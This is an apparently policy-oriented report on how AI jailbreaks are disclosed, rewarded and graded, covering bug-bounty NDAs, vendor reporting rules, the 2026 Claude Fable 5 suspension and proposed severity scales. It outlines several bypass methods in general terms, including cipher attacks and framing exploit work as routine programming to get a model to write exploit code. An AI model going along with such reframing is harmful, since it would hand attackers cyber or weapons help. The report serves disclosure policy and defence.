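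Other people may also find the attack without a description of it. Shortly after Barton-Cooper made his template, Pliny independently developed and published a jailbreak based on a similar idea, which worked on GPT-5.2. It was public while Barton-Cooper was still trying to get companies to respond. FAR.AI later found many universal jailbreaks by combining known techniques, as Barton-Cooper had done.

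This is good evidence that people rediscover the ideas behind jailbreaks, but it doesn't give a rate, since nobody counts the attacks that only one person ever found. Rediscovery rates for software flaws don't directly apply to jailbreaks, because it is harder to define what counts as the same attack. Two people with the same idea for a jailbreak will write different prompts, and a company that blocks one may not block the other, whereas researchers who find the same software bug are looking at the same lines of code, which one patch fixes.

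Rediscovery weakens the case for long secrecy more than it weakens the case for redaction. A researcher who finds an attack can publish the idea but withhold the polished prompt, since most people who read about an idea never do the work of making it reliable.

### Deciding alone

Barton-Cooper thought something was missing if an independent researcher had to settle such questions himself. He had to judge the biological risk, the chance that someone could rebuild the template, and the companies' intentions, and few people know enough about all three. A finder also has personal reasons to publish, such as credit, and may be annoyed at being ignored.

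When several people hold the same attack, any one of them can publish it, so the least cautious person decides for everyone. If five people independently find an attack and each has a 10% chance of publishing it in full, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Each finder can reduce it by giving weight to what the others would probably choose, but jailbreak finders rarely know who the others are.

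Many finders decide alone what to publish because they can't get anyone to discuss it with them. Before publishing *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), the research team wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. They also emailed safety researchers whose addresses were on Anthropic's papers, and one replied. The team sent OpenAI a full transcript of a successful attack on GPT-5.5, and support staff thanked them and passed it on to the people responsible. The paper came out in September, about five months after the first email.

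An independent clearinghouse could take over much of this work, but a finder can get a second opinion without waiting for one. AISI's check on its own paper would be fairly easy to copy on a small scale. The finder could give the draft to a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the attack and ask them to try to rebuild it in a week. If the colleague succeeds, the draft contains too much detail. The colleague would need to be trustworthy, because a successful test leaves one more person with a working jailbreak.

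## Bug bounties that keep attacks secret

Someone who finds an attack but doesn't want to decide alone what to publish can leave the decision to a vendor and be paid for reporting the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks that would help someone make a biological weapon. Participants must first sign a non-disclosure agreement, which keeps their findings secret indefinitely unless the company agrees to release them.

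### What the companies pay for

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI opened applications for a bounty on GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions with a single prompt, in a new chat and without triggering moderation. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. OpenAI dropped GPT-5.5 in late July and said it would tell the programme's researchers about later changes, so outsiders may not know which models the bounty now covers.

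Anthropic runs a similar bounty. It began in August 2024 with rewards of up to $15,000, and by mid-2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Applicants need relevant experience, and a jailbreak has to get answers to harmful biological questions that Anthropic chose in advance. Anthropic explained in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it pays more for a jailbreak that works on more questions and gets better answers.

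Finding such a jailbreak takes a lot of work. In Anthropic's public challenge to an earlier defence, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic calculated that its top reward, then $26,000, would pay $520 an hour for that much work. That is generous, but most people who try get little or nothing. Four top rewards shared among all 339 would have come to about $307 each.

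The company that pays also decides whether a jailbreak counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants can't see the grading rules. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that people who signed up for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty would have no recourse if the company rejected their work, and the NDA would presumably still bind them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rules and let independent experts hear appeals.

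### Telling a second vendor

OpenAI's NDA covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose jailbreaks outside it without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". If an attack works on only one company's model, these terms mainly prevent publication. If it works on several companies' models, the terms may also keep the other companies from learning that they are vulnerable.

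Read literally, the Anthropic terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote forbid reporting to OpenAI without Anthropic's permission, and OpenAI's terms seem to forbid reporting to Anthropic without OpenAI's. But Anthropic, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. That policy covers ordinary software flaws and excludes model testing, so a bounty participant couldn't safely rely on it.

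Suppose someone has a jailbreak that would win both companies' top rewards, $85,000 in total. To claim the second reward, they would have to show the second company what they had already given the first. They could ask for permission, and both companies might well grant it. But if they got no answer, they would have to choose between possibly breaking a contract and possibly leaving a company unaware of a dangerous jailbreak.

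Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the bounties to adopt the narrower NDA they propose for their clearinghouse, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies. The exception for other companies would reduce security only slightly, since the secrecy isn't meant to keep attacks from rivals' safety teams.

Anthropic already accepts much of this for cyber jailbreaks. In summer 2026, after the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for reporting cyber jailbreaks in that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected vendors, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports.

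Finders who agree the timing of publication with Anthropic could still wait a long time. In its bounty policy for ordinary software flaws, dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it. If the cyber programme works the same way, Anthropic could postpone publication indefinitely, which CERT/CC's 45-day limit is designed to prevent. Anthropic does set target dates for flaws it finds in other companies' software.

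Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it came under outside pressure, not because the risk is lower. That is plausible, but a mistake about biology is also harder to undo. A software maker can patch a flaw found by a jailbroken model faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. This could justify stricter secrecy towards the public, but it doesn't explain why someone who finds a jailbreak should need permission to warn OpenAI.

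### Why most vendors exclude jailbreaks

Most other vendors don't pay for jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the flaw-reporting rules of 264 companies with substantial AI products, searching bounty platforms, company websites and standard security-contact files. They took the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

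They then classified every passage about AI in those 48 policies. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and only three companies accepted them. Nine of ten companies that mentioned model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it, wanted reports of it. Copying a model threatens the company's own property, while a jailbreak mostly harms other people. The most common reasons companies gave for excluding any kind of AI problem were that it had no demonstrable security impact and that the model was behaving as expected.

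Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounties since at least October 2023, when it ruled out reports of bad content that users produce in their "own session" (Google, 2023). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google kept the exclusion when it launched a new AI bounty in October 2025. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary security bounties, which protect account holders and their data, but a user who asks a model for help with a biological weapon is the attacker, and the victims are other people.

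Google also argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix and may be impossible to stop completely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them. Anthropic tested that idea on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on those variations. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

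The result is impressive, but it probably makes the method look better than it is. The later prompts came from the same exercise, so many may have used the same tricks as the earlier ones. False alarms also rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult but harmless biology questions. Anthropic says it can often deal with a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. So Google is right that some jailbreaks need long-term work, but many apparently don't, and a company can't tell which kind it has until it sees the report.

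The other companies have given less explanation. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed Meta's bounties as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. Meta has objected that some AI problems "cannot consistently be reproduced", according to Piao and colleagues. In a policy file that expired in June 2026, xAI tied its payments to security impact and excluded flaws that don't affect its users or employees. It directed jailbreak reports to a separate safety email address.

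OpenAI's position is less consistent. It has argued that problems with models don't suit bounties because nobody can fix them directly, and it excluded jailbreaks from the public bounty for safety problems that it opened on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026). Yet it pays $50,000 for a biological jailbreak. It evidently thinks some jailbreaks are worth knowing about even if it can't repair the weakness behind them, and the same would be true for Google and Meta.

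The table shows the most recent terms for jailbreaks at each of these companies.

| Programme | As of | Who can report a jailbreak | Top reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | July 2026 | Approved applicants | $50,000 | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, biological | August 2026 | Approved applicants | $35,000 | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | August 2026 | Anyone | None | Yes, at an agreed time |
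| OpenAI, public safety bounty | March 2026 | Jailbreaks excluded | None | Not applicable |
| Google | August 2026 | Jailbreaks excluded | None | Not applicable |
| Meta | August 2026 | Jailbreaks excluded | None | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | August 2026 | Jailbreaks excluded | None | Not applicable |

Companies that build products on other companies' models are even less likely to have suitable rules. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of companies that provide models had disclosure rules mentioning AI, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. Someone who jailbreaks a shop's AI assistant may have no way to report it to the shop, and may not know whose model the assistant uses. They recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's maker or tell finders who made the model.

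They also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The policies mostly covered technical flaws such as unauthorized access and data leaks.

This mismatch isn't good evidence that companies neglect jailbreaks in particular. The database relies heavily on news reports, which tend to cover failures that anyone can see, and a model can give a false or biased answer without a jailbreak. To hear about such answers, a company needs a good complaints system more than embargoes and bounties. Piao and colleagues also couldn't measure private bounties, which offer the largest rewards for jailbreaks.

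### Selling early access

A finder can also sell a jailbreak to an intermediary such as 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in many companies' AI models and sells access to the reports. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safety guardrails, far less than OpenAI pays for a biological one. The highest price, $15,000, is for extracting a model's parameters. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 795 hidden ones, so about 90% are available only to customers. 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that vendors use to fix their systems.

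This has some advantages for a cross-vendor attack. The finder deals with one buyer and gets paid, and 0DIN eventually publishes some reports. Customers who run products on the affected models can add their own filters while the vendors work on a fix. The low prices may also be reasonable, since 0DIN rates many of its published jailbreaks as low severity.

But it is unfair to everyone who doesn't pay. A small company whose chatbot uses one of the affected models could stay exposed for most of a year while a larger competitor knows what to block. CERT/CC also tells some people before others, but it chooses them because they can help fix the flaw, whereas 0DIN chooses at least partly by who pays. 0DIN also has a reason to delay publication even after vendors have fixed a jailbreak, because its customers pay for information that isn't public.

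Each new customer also makes a leak more likely. Customers need enough detail to test their own products, so a report may pass through several teams at each company. A criminal might even subscribe to get hundreds of jailbreaks that vendors may not have fixed. The risk depends on how carefully 0DIN checks its customers and how much of each attack it shows them.

### Testing without permission

People who look for jailbreaks outside a bounty usually break the vendor's usage policy, and the vendor could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. A safe harbour is meant to remove that risk. Piao and colleagues cite several earlier calls for AI companies to offer researchers such protection. They found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. But a safe harbour normally protects only research that the rest of the policy allows, and most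 of these policies don't accept jailbreaks.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic also invites people to email jailbreaks to its user-safety address with enough detail to reproduce them. Anyone who does this sends Anthropic evidence that they may have broken its rules, without a clear promise that Anthropic won't act on it.

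The promise also covers only legal action, not account bans. A ban is probably the more realistic threat, and it would end a researcher's testing. Companies can exempt testers when they want to, as they did for the UK AI Security Institute's work on Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

Even the right address can be hard to find. Emails about the 2026 cipher attack went to Anthropic's user-safety address, but the company's May 2026 bounty policy gives a different address for jailbreaks, one meant for model bug bounties. The emails may simply have gone to the wrong team.

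Joining a bounty presumably solves the legal problem, since a company can hardly object to testing it has invited. But a researcher who wants clear permission to look for biological jailbreaks has to give up the right to publish what they find. Under a safe harbour that covered jailbreaks, the company would promise not to sue or ban researchers who tested in good faith and reported privately, and those researchers could still publish a general account later.

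Companies might reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, but they could reduce that risk by having testers register in advance. Anthropic already requires people who test for ordinary software flaws in its bug bounty program to use a HackerOne email address for their test accounts and label their traffic with their HackerOne name. It could ask people who test for jailbreaks to do the same, and treat unlabelled attempts as it does now.

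### What the silence protects

The vendors have a serious case for secrecy. Anthropic considers a publicly available universal jailbreak the most important threat to its defences against biological and chemical misuse. It expects that someone without expertise would need weeks or months of guidance to make a weapon, and that few such people could find a good jailbreak themselves. A published jailbreak would remove that obstacle. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. Each one that a finder publishes before a fix makes that prediction less likely to hold.

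A jailbreak may be unsafe to publish even after a company fixes it. The same prompt may still work on a competitor's model or an open-weight one, and the company may lose the fix in a later version. These are good reasons to keep the exact prompts, as well as the harmful answers, secret for a long time.

But OpenAI's NDA also covers findings and communications. An attacker would learn little from an email in which OpenAI disputed how serious a jailbreak was, or from the fact that someone had won the top reward. Keeping these secret mostly spares the company embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than public safety. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty and asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

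The breadth of the NDAs fits this charge but doesn't prove a motive. Lawyers often write broad agreements out of habit, and both companies have published bad news about their own models. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its bounty and other tests had found several working jailbreaks, and OpenAI disclosed jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6. But the companies chose what to reveal, and outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's prediction or its claims about quick fixes, because many of the people best placed to do so have signed its NDA.

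Secrecy may also drive away the people bounties are meant to attract. Many finders want credit, and an NDA takes away most of it, so companies have to offer more money or lose them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for jailbreaks on black markets, and has said it might raise its rewards if it learned that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it pays. Looser terms might attract some finders for less money. One Hacker News user wrote that OpenAI's biological bounty was well within their interests, but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". If such people look for jailbreaks anyway, they may post them on social media before OpenAI knows about them.

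## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

Companies usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, but in June 2026 a report about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reached the US government, which made its own judgement. Anthropic withdrew the model three days after releasing it. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they took more than two weeks to settle the matter.

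### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stricter safeguards, after doubling the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch.

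Researchers at Amazon then got past those safeguards by presenting security work as ordinary programming. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS writes that US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and shut off access.

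On Friday 12 June the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Tom's Hardware, the ban covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The US had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

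Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's view of the old safeguards makes the case for the suspension look weaker.

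The suspension also served as a crude embargo. Techzine described the technique within about a week of the directive, well before the new classifier was ready, but by then nobody could try it on Fable 5. A company can suspend a model this way only if it hosts the model itself, and it can't suspend its rivals' models.

### How dangerous was it?

In its short public case, the administration said that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company's first statement also said that Anthropic had reviewed the technique and found that it revealed only minor, already known flaws.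 The company warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from being released.

Officials had some reason to be cautious. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a hole in the safeguards could have given the public access to abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. CNAS also notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. An official who heard that Amazon had obtained exploit code couldn't easily tell whether the technique could produce something worse.

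Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The outputs in Amazon's report therefore gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere.

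Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes only a comparison with other models. That comparison is strong evidence about the outputs in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. According to Techzine, the researchers had used code with publicly catalogued flaws, which weaker models could be expected to find. Applying the technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would have been a better test.

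Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, says she was the only outside expert to read the report. She thinks no jailbreak occurred, because finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is what defenders do every day. More than a hundred security specialists joined her in an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Moussouris knows this area of law well, having served from 2013 to 2017 in the expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries, and won exemptions for defensive security research.

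The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. By the usual definition this was one, since Fable 5 refused to do a security review and then did much of the same work when the request was described differently. Anthropic also lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. But a script that tests whether a patch works can be nearly the same program as a demonstration of the flaw, which is probably why Moussouris considered the work defensive and the government considered it an attack.

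Anthropic says the technique reached only what it calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. A jailbreak can get into this margin without reaching anything harmful, and Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right, and the failure of the safeguards gave attackers very little.

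### Penalising one vendor

The Amazon technique wasn't clearly a cross-vendor attack, since the other models may have given the same answers without any jailbreak. But the possibly dangerous output was available from at least three companies, and the government acted against only one of them. Moussouris argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers because it didn't cover open-weight and Chinese models.

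Attackers can choose which model to use, so suspending one model helps only if the remaining ones are harder to jailbreak or less useful to an attacker. In July, FAR.AI launched a public comparison of how much it would cost to jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the comparison, is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

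Acting against one company can still make sense when its model can do something its rivals' models can't. That was the government's best argument in June, because a leak of Mythos 5's abilities would have been much worse than a leak of Haiku 4.5's. But someone needed to check whether those abilities had leaked, and running the report's examples on other public models would have been a quick first test. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry before the government decides how to respond.

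Penalising any bypass also gives companies a reason to weaken their safeguards. If a company lets its model do routine security work, there is no safeguard on that work to bypass. Anthropic blocked much of it as a precaution, so researchers could report a jailbreak when they obtained something Haiku 4.5 would have given them without one. A company worried about another suspension might find it safest to block less, or to block so much that defenders stop using the model.

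Since the suspension, researchers who want a quiet fix may hesitate to report a jailbreak to a government, or to a company that might pass the report to one. The episode has also shown those who want attention that an early report to the right official can achieve more than months of unanswered emails. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, the company named in the first report could bear the whole penalty. Researchers could reduce that risk by trying an attack on several vendors' models before reporting it, and by sending the report to all those vendors at once.

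Rival AI companies have a more obvious motive, because they could gain far more from a competitor's suspension than from any bounty. They also have the skill and computing power to test each other's products. Nothing suggests that Amazon had this motive. It is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the suspension interrupted its own business too. But a government that relies on a company's report about a competitor should at least reproduce the result itself.

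The pressure led Anthropic to produce a new classifier in less than three weeks and open a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks without a non-disclosure agreement. By contrast, Kuszmar says the Inception prompts still worked on Claude nearly nineteen months after CERT/CC's advisory. A credible threat evidently speeds up fixes for jailbreaks, as Schneier argued it does for software. But in this case every Fable 5 user lost access to the model over a jailbreak that probably mattered less than many that companies have ignored.

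A government also can't make "no jailbreaks" the condition for keeping a model on sale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible attack. The proof doesn't cover how hard the remaining attacks are to find or how much harm they would do, so a severity scale has to measure both.

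### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and uses four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
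| Breadth: how many tasks, targets or types of flaw it works on | A single flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

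The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits something basic about the model that will take a long time to fix, as many attacks on alignment could.

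In an invented example, a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to exploit flaws in several kinds of office software. The jailbreak speeds up experts considerably without replacing them, works on a fair range of tasks and usually succeeds within a few tries. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and that a total of 1–4 is low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical.

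| | Finder keeps it confidential | Finder publishes the prompt | Free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Level | CJS-2, medium | CJS-3, high | CJS-0, none |

Publication raises the jailbreak from medium to high, although the model and the prompt stay the same. With these equal bands, going from 0 to 4 on discoverability always adds one level. The last column follows one of Anthropic's examples, about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

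Counting publication toward a jailbreak's score makes sense, since more people can use a public jailbreak. But a company that fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first will then fix one posted online before an equally bad one reported confidentially. The finder could therefore get a faster fix by publishing, or by threatening to. A company could avoid rewarding this by scoring each confidential report twice, once as it stands and once as if it were public, and using the higher score to set the deadline for a fix.

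A discoverability score of zero is also optimistic for many confidential jailbreaks. Pliny the Liberator, who also claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5, had published a jailbreak much like Barton-Cooper's template while the template was still private. The draft gives the highest discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public", but the assessor has to guess how easy a technique is to find, and finders and companies have often guessed differently.

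Adding the scores can also rank a jailbreak that provides little capability above one that provides a lot. In the simplified version above, a jailbreak with a capability gain of only 1 could total 13 and count as critical if it was broad, easy to use and public. One with a capability gain of 4 could total 5, or medium, if it was narrow, hard to use and secret. An assessor could raise the second rating but not lower the first. Different weights or cut-offs in the final version might solve this, and the draft is explicitly an early one.

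On this scale, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would presumably be CJS-0, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code. That is a reasonable result, but Anthropic helped design the scale just after making the same argument to the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but warn that companies have an incentive to understate how serious jailbreaks of their own models are. A rating from an outside assessor using the same scale would be more convincing.

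### What the other schemes measure

CNAS had proposed its own criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The first, universality, is the range of requests a jailbreak works for, from a single prompt to several unrelated subjects. Depth is whether it works only in a single exchange or also in a longer conversation or while a model carries out a long task on its own. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting help is, and diffusion to how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS doesn't combine the criteria into a score. It wants officials to match their response to the overall risk, from asking for a patch to restricting access to verified users or shutting the model off.

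Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, and it matters more as models do longer tasks. A jailbreak that yields one bad answer is less useful to an attacker than one that lasts for hours while the model works through a company's network.

CNAS's diffusion criterion is also more useful than Anthropic's discoverability criterion for deciding what to publish. CNAS treats publishing a working prompt as worse than publishing a technique. Anthropic's draft gives the top discoverability score to any technique that is already public. A finder who published a general description but withheld the prompt, much as the UK AI Security Institute withheld the details of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, would get some credit for restraint under CNAS's criteria and might get none under Anthropic's.

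But CNAS would also have the government "authorize public disclosure", a permission that finders who go through CERT/CC don't need. Under the CNAS process, officials might keep a jailbreak secret for reasons unrelated to any fix, and CNAS doesn't propose a time limit. Some official control over the details may be justified for a jailbreak that helps with weapons, but letting a government stop a finder from saying that a popular product is unsafe would be much harder to justify.

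In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four, which isn't surprising, since Anthropic is a member. Anthropic's fourth, discoverability, is missing from that list. If the Forum has left it out of the scheme, publishing a jailbreak wouldn't raise its grade, and companies would have no reason to treat confidential reports as less urgent than published ones. The grade would also be a weaker guide to how soon an attack was likely.

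### What happened with CVSS

Both Anthropic and the Forum took the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a model. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has been the standard for nearly two decades. It gave vendors, customers and regulators a common way to say how bad a flaw was, but there was no equivalent for jailbreaks in June 2026.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that people then used CVSS to decide what to fix first, which it does badly. The base score describes how severe a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it, whether attackers can reach the affected system or how much that system matters to its owner. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

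Better methods add some of the missing information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 kinds of data to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation using EPSS can cover the same risk as one using CVSS with about an eighth of the work. CISA now sets federal agencies' repair deadlines using a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) instead of CVSS.

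An EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build now. Security firms around the world can observe attempts to exploit software flaws and share what they see, but attempts to jailbreak Claude or ChatGPT appear mostly in Anthropic's or OpenAI's own records. An independent forecaster would need the companies to share that data. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could start by sharing it among themselves, since the agreement they signed in March 2025 covers sharing information about threats as well as jailbreaks (*FMF Information Sharing*).

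Jailbreak scales also leave out how a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber compares a company running a customer service chatbot with one whose model can change live computer systems. The same jailbreak could embarrass the first company and shut down the second. CNAS's depth criterion captures part of this difference, but only the company using the model knows what the model can reach. Most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances, and Resilient Cyber expects the same with jailbreak scores.

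Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent standards body run the scale than the companies whose models it grades. It favours OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies, so the companies would still have some influence, but less control than if they ran the scale themselves.

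### Counting the vendors

Neither Anthropic's draft nor CNAS's criteria count how many vendors a jailbreak affects. In Anthropic's draft, "breadth" covers tasks, targets and types of flaw, while CNAS's "universality" covers requests and subjects. CNAS would test each jailbreak on many companies' models, but it has no criterion for the result. The Forum's "scope" could mean the range of tasks or of products. CVSS doesn't count vendors either, although software advisories usually list them separately.

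At least one existing score does count them. The jailbreak buyer 0DIN gives each one up to 10 points in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and *F* the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 because it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gives answers rated at 80%. It would score 5.2 if it affected only one vendor and two models, and 8.4 if it affected every vendor and model.

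The formula has the opposite weakness to Anthropic's draft. None of its terms accounts for whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, so a jailbreak that reliably extracted harmless trivia from every vendor's models might score highly. The two approaches would rank the same jailbreaks quite differently.

Anthropic's draft could lead a company to rate an attack as less serious because it also works on other vendors' models. Under the draft, capability gain is low if other widely available models can do the same thing. Suppose one prompt gets five companies' models to write equally dangerous attack code. Each company could argue that its model adds nothing to what the other four provide, and all five could record CJS-0. The draft could prevent this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what attackers can get without the jailbreak. In the Fable 5 case, that would have meant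 checking whether Haiku 4.5 and the other models gave their answers without a jailbreak.

For disclosure, a list of affected vendors is more useful than the share of vendors affected, because a finder or coordinator has to know whom to warn. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly when it identifies a significant jailbreak. It did not promise to notify rival vendors, which would have to rely on the Forum's agreement or hear from the finder.

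## What attackers and defenders have done with published attacks

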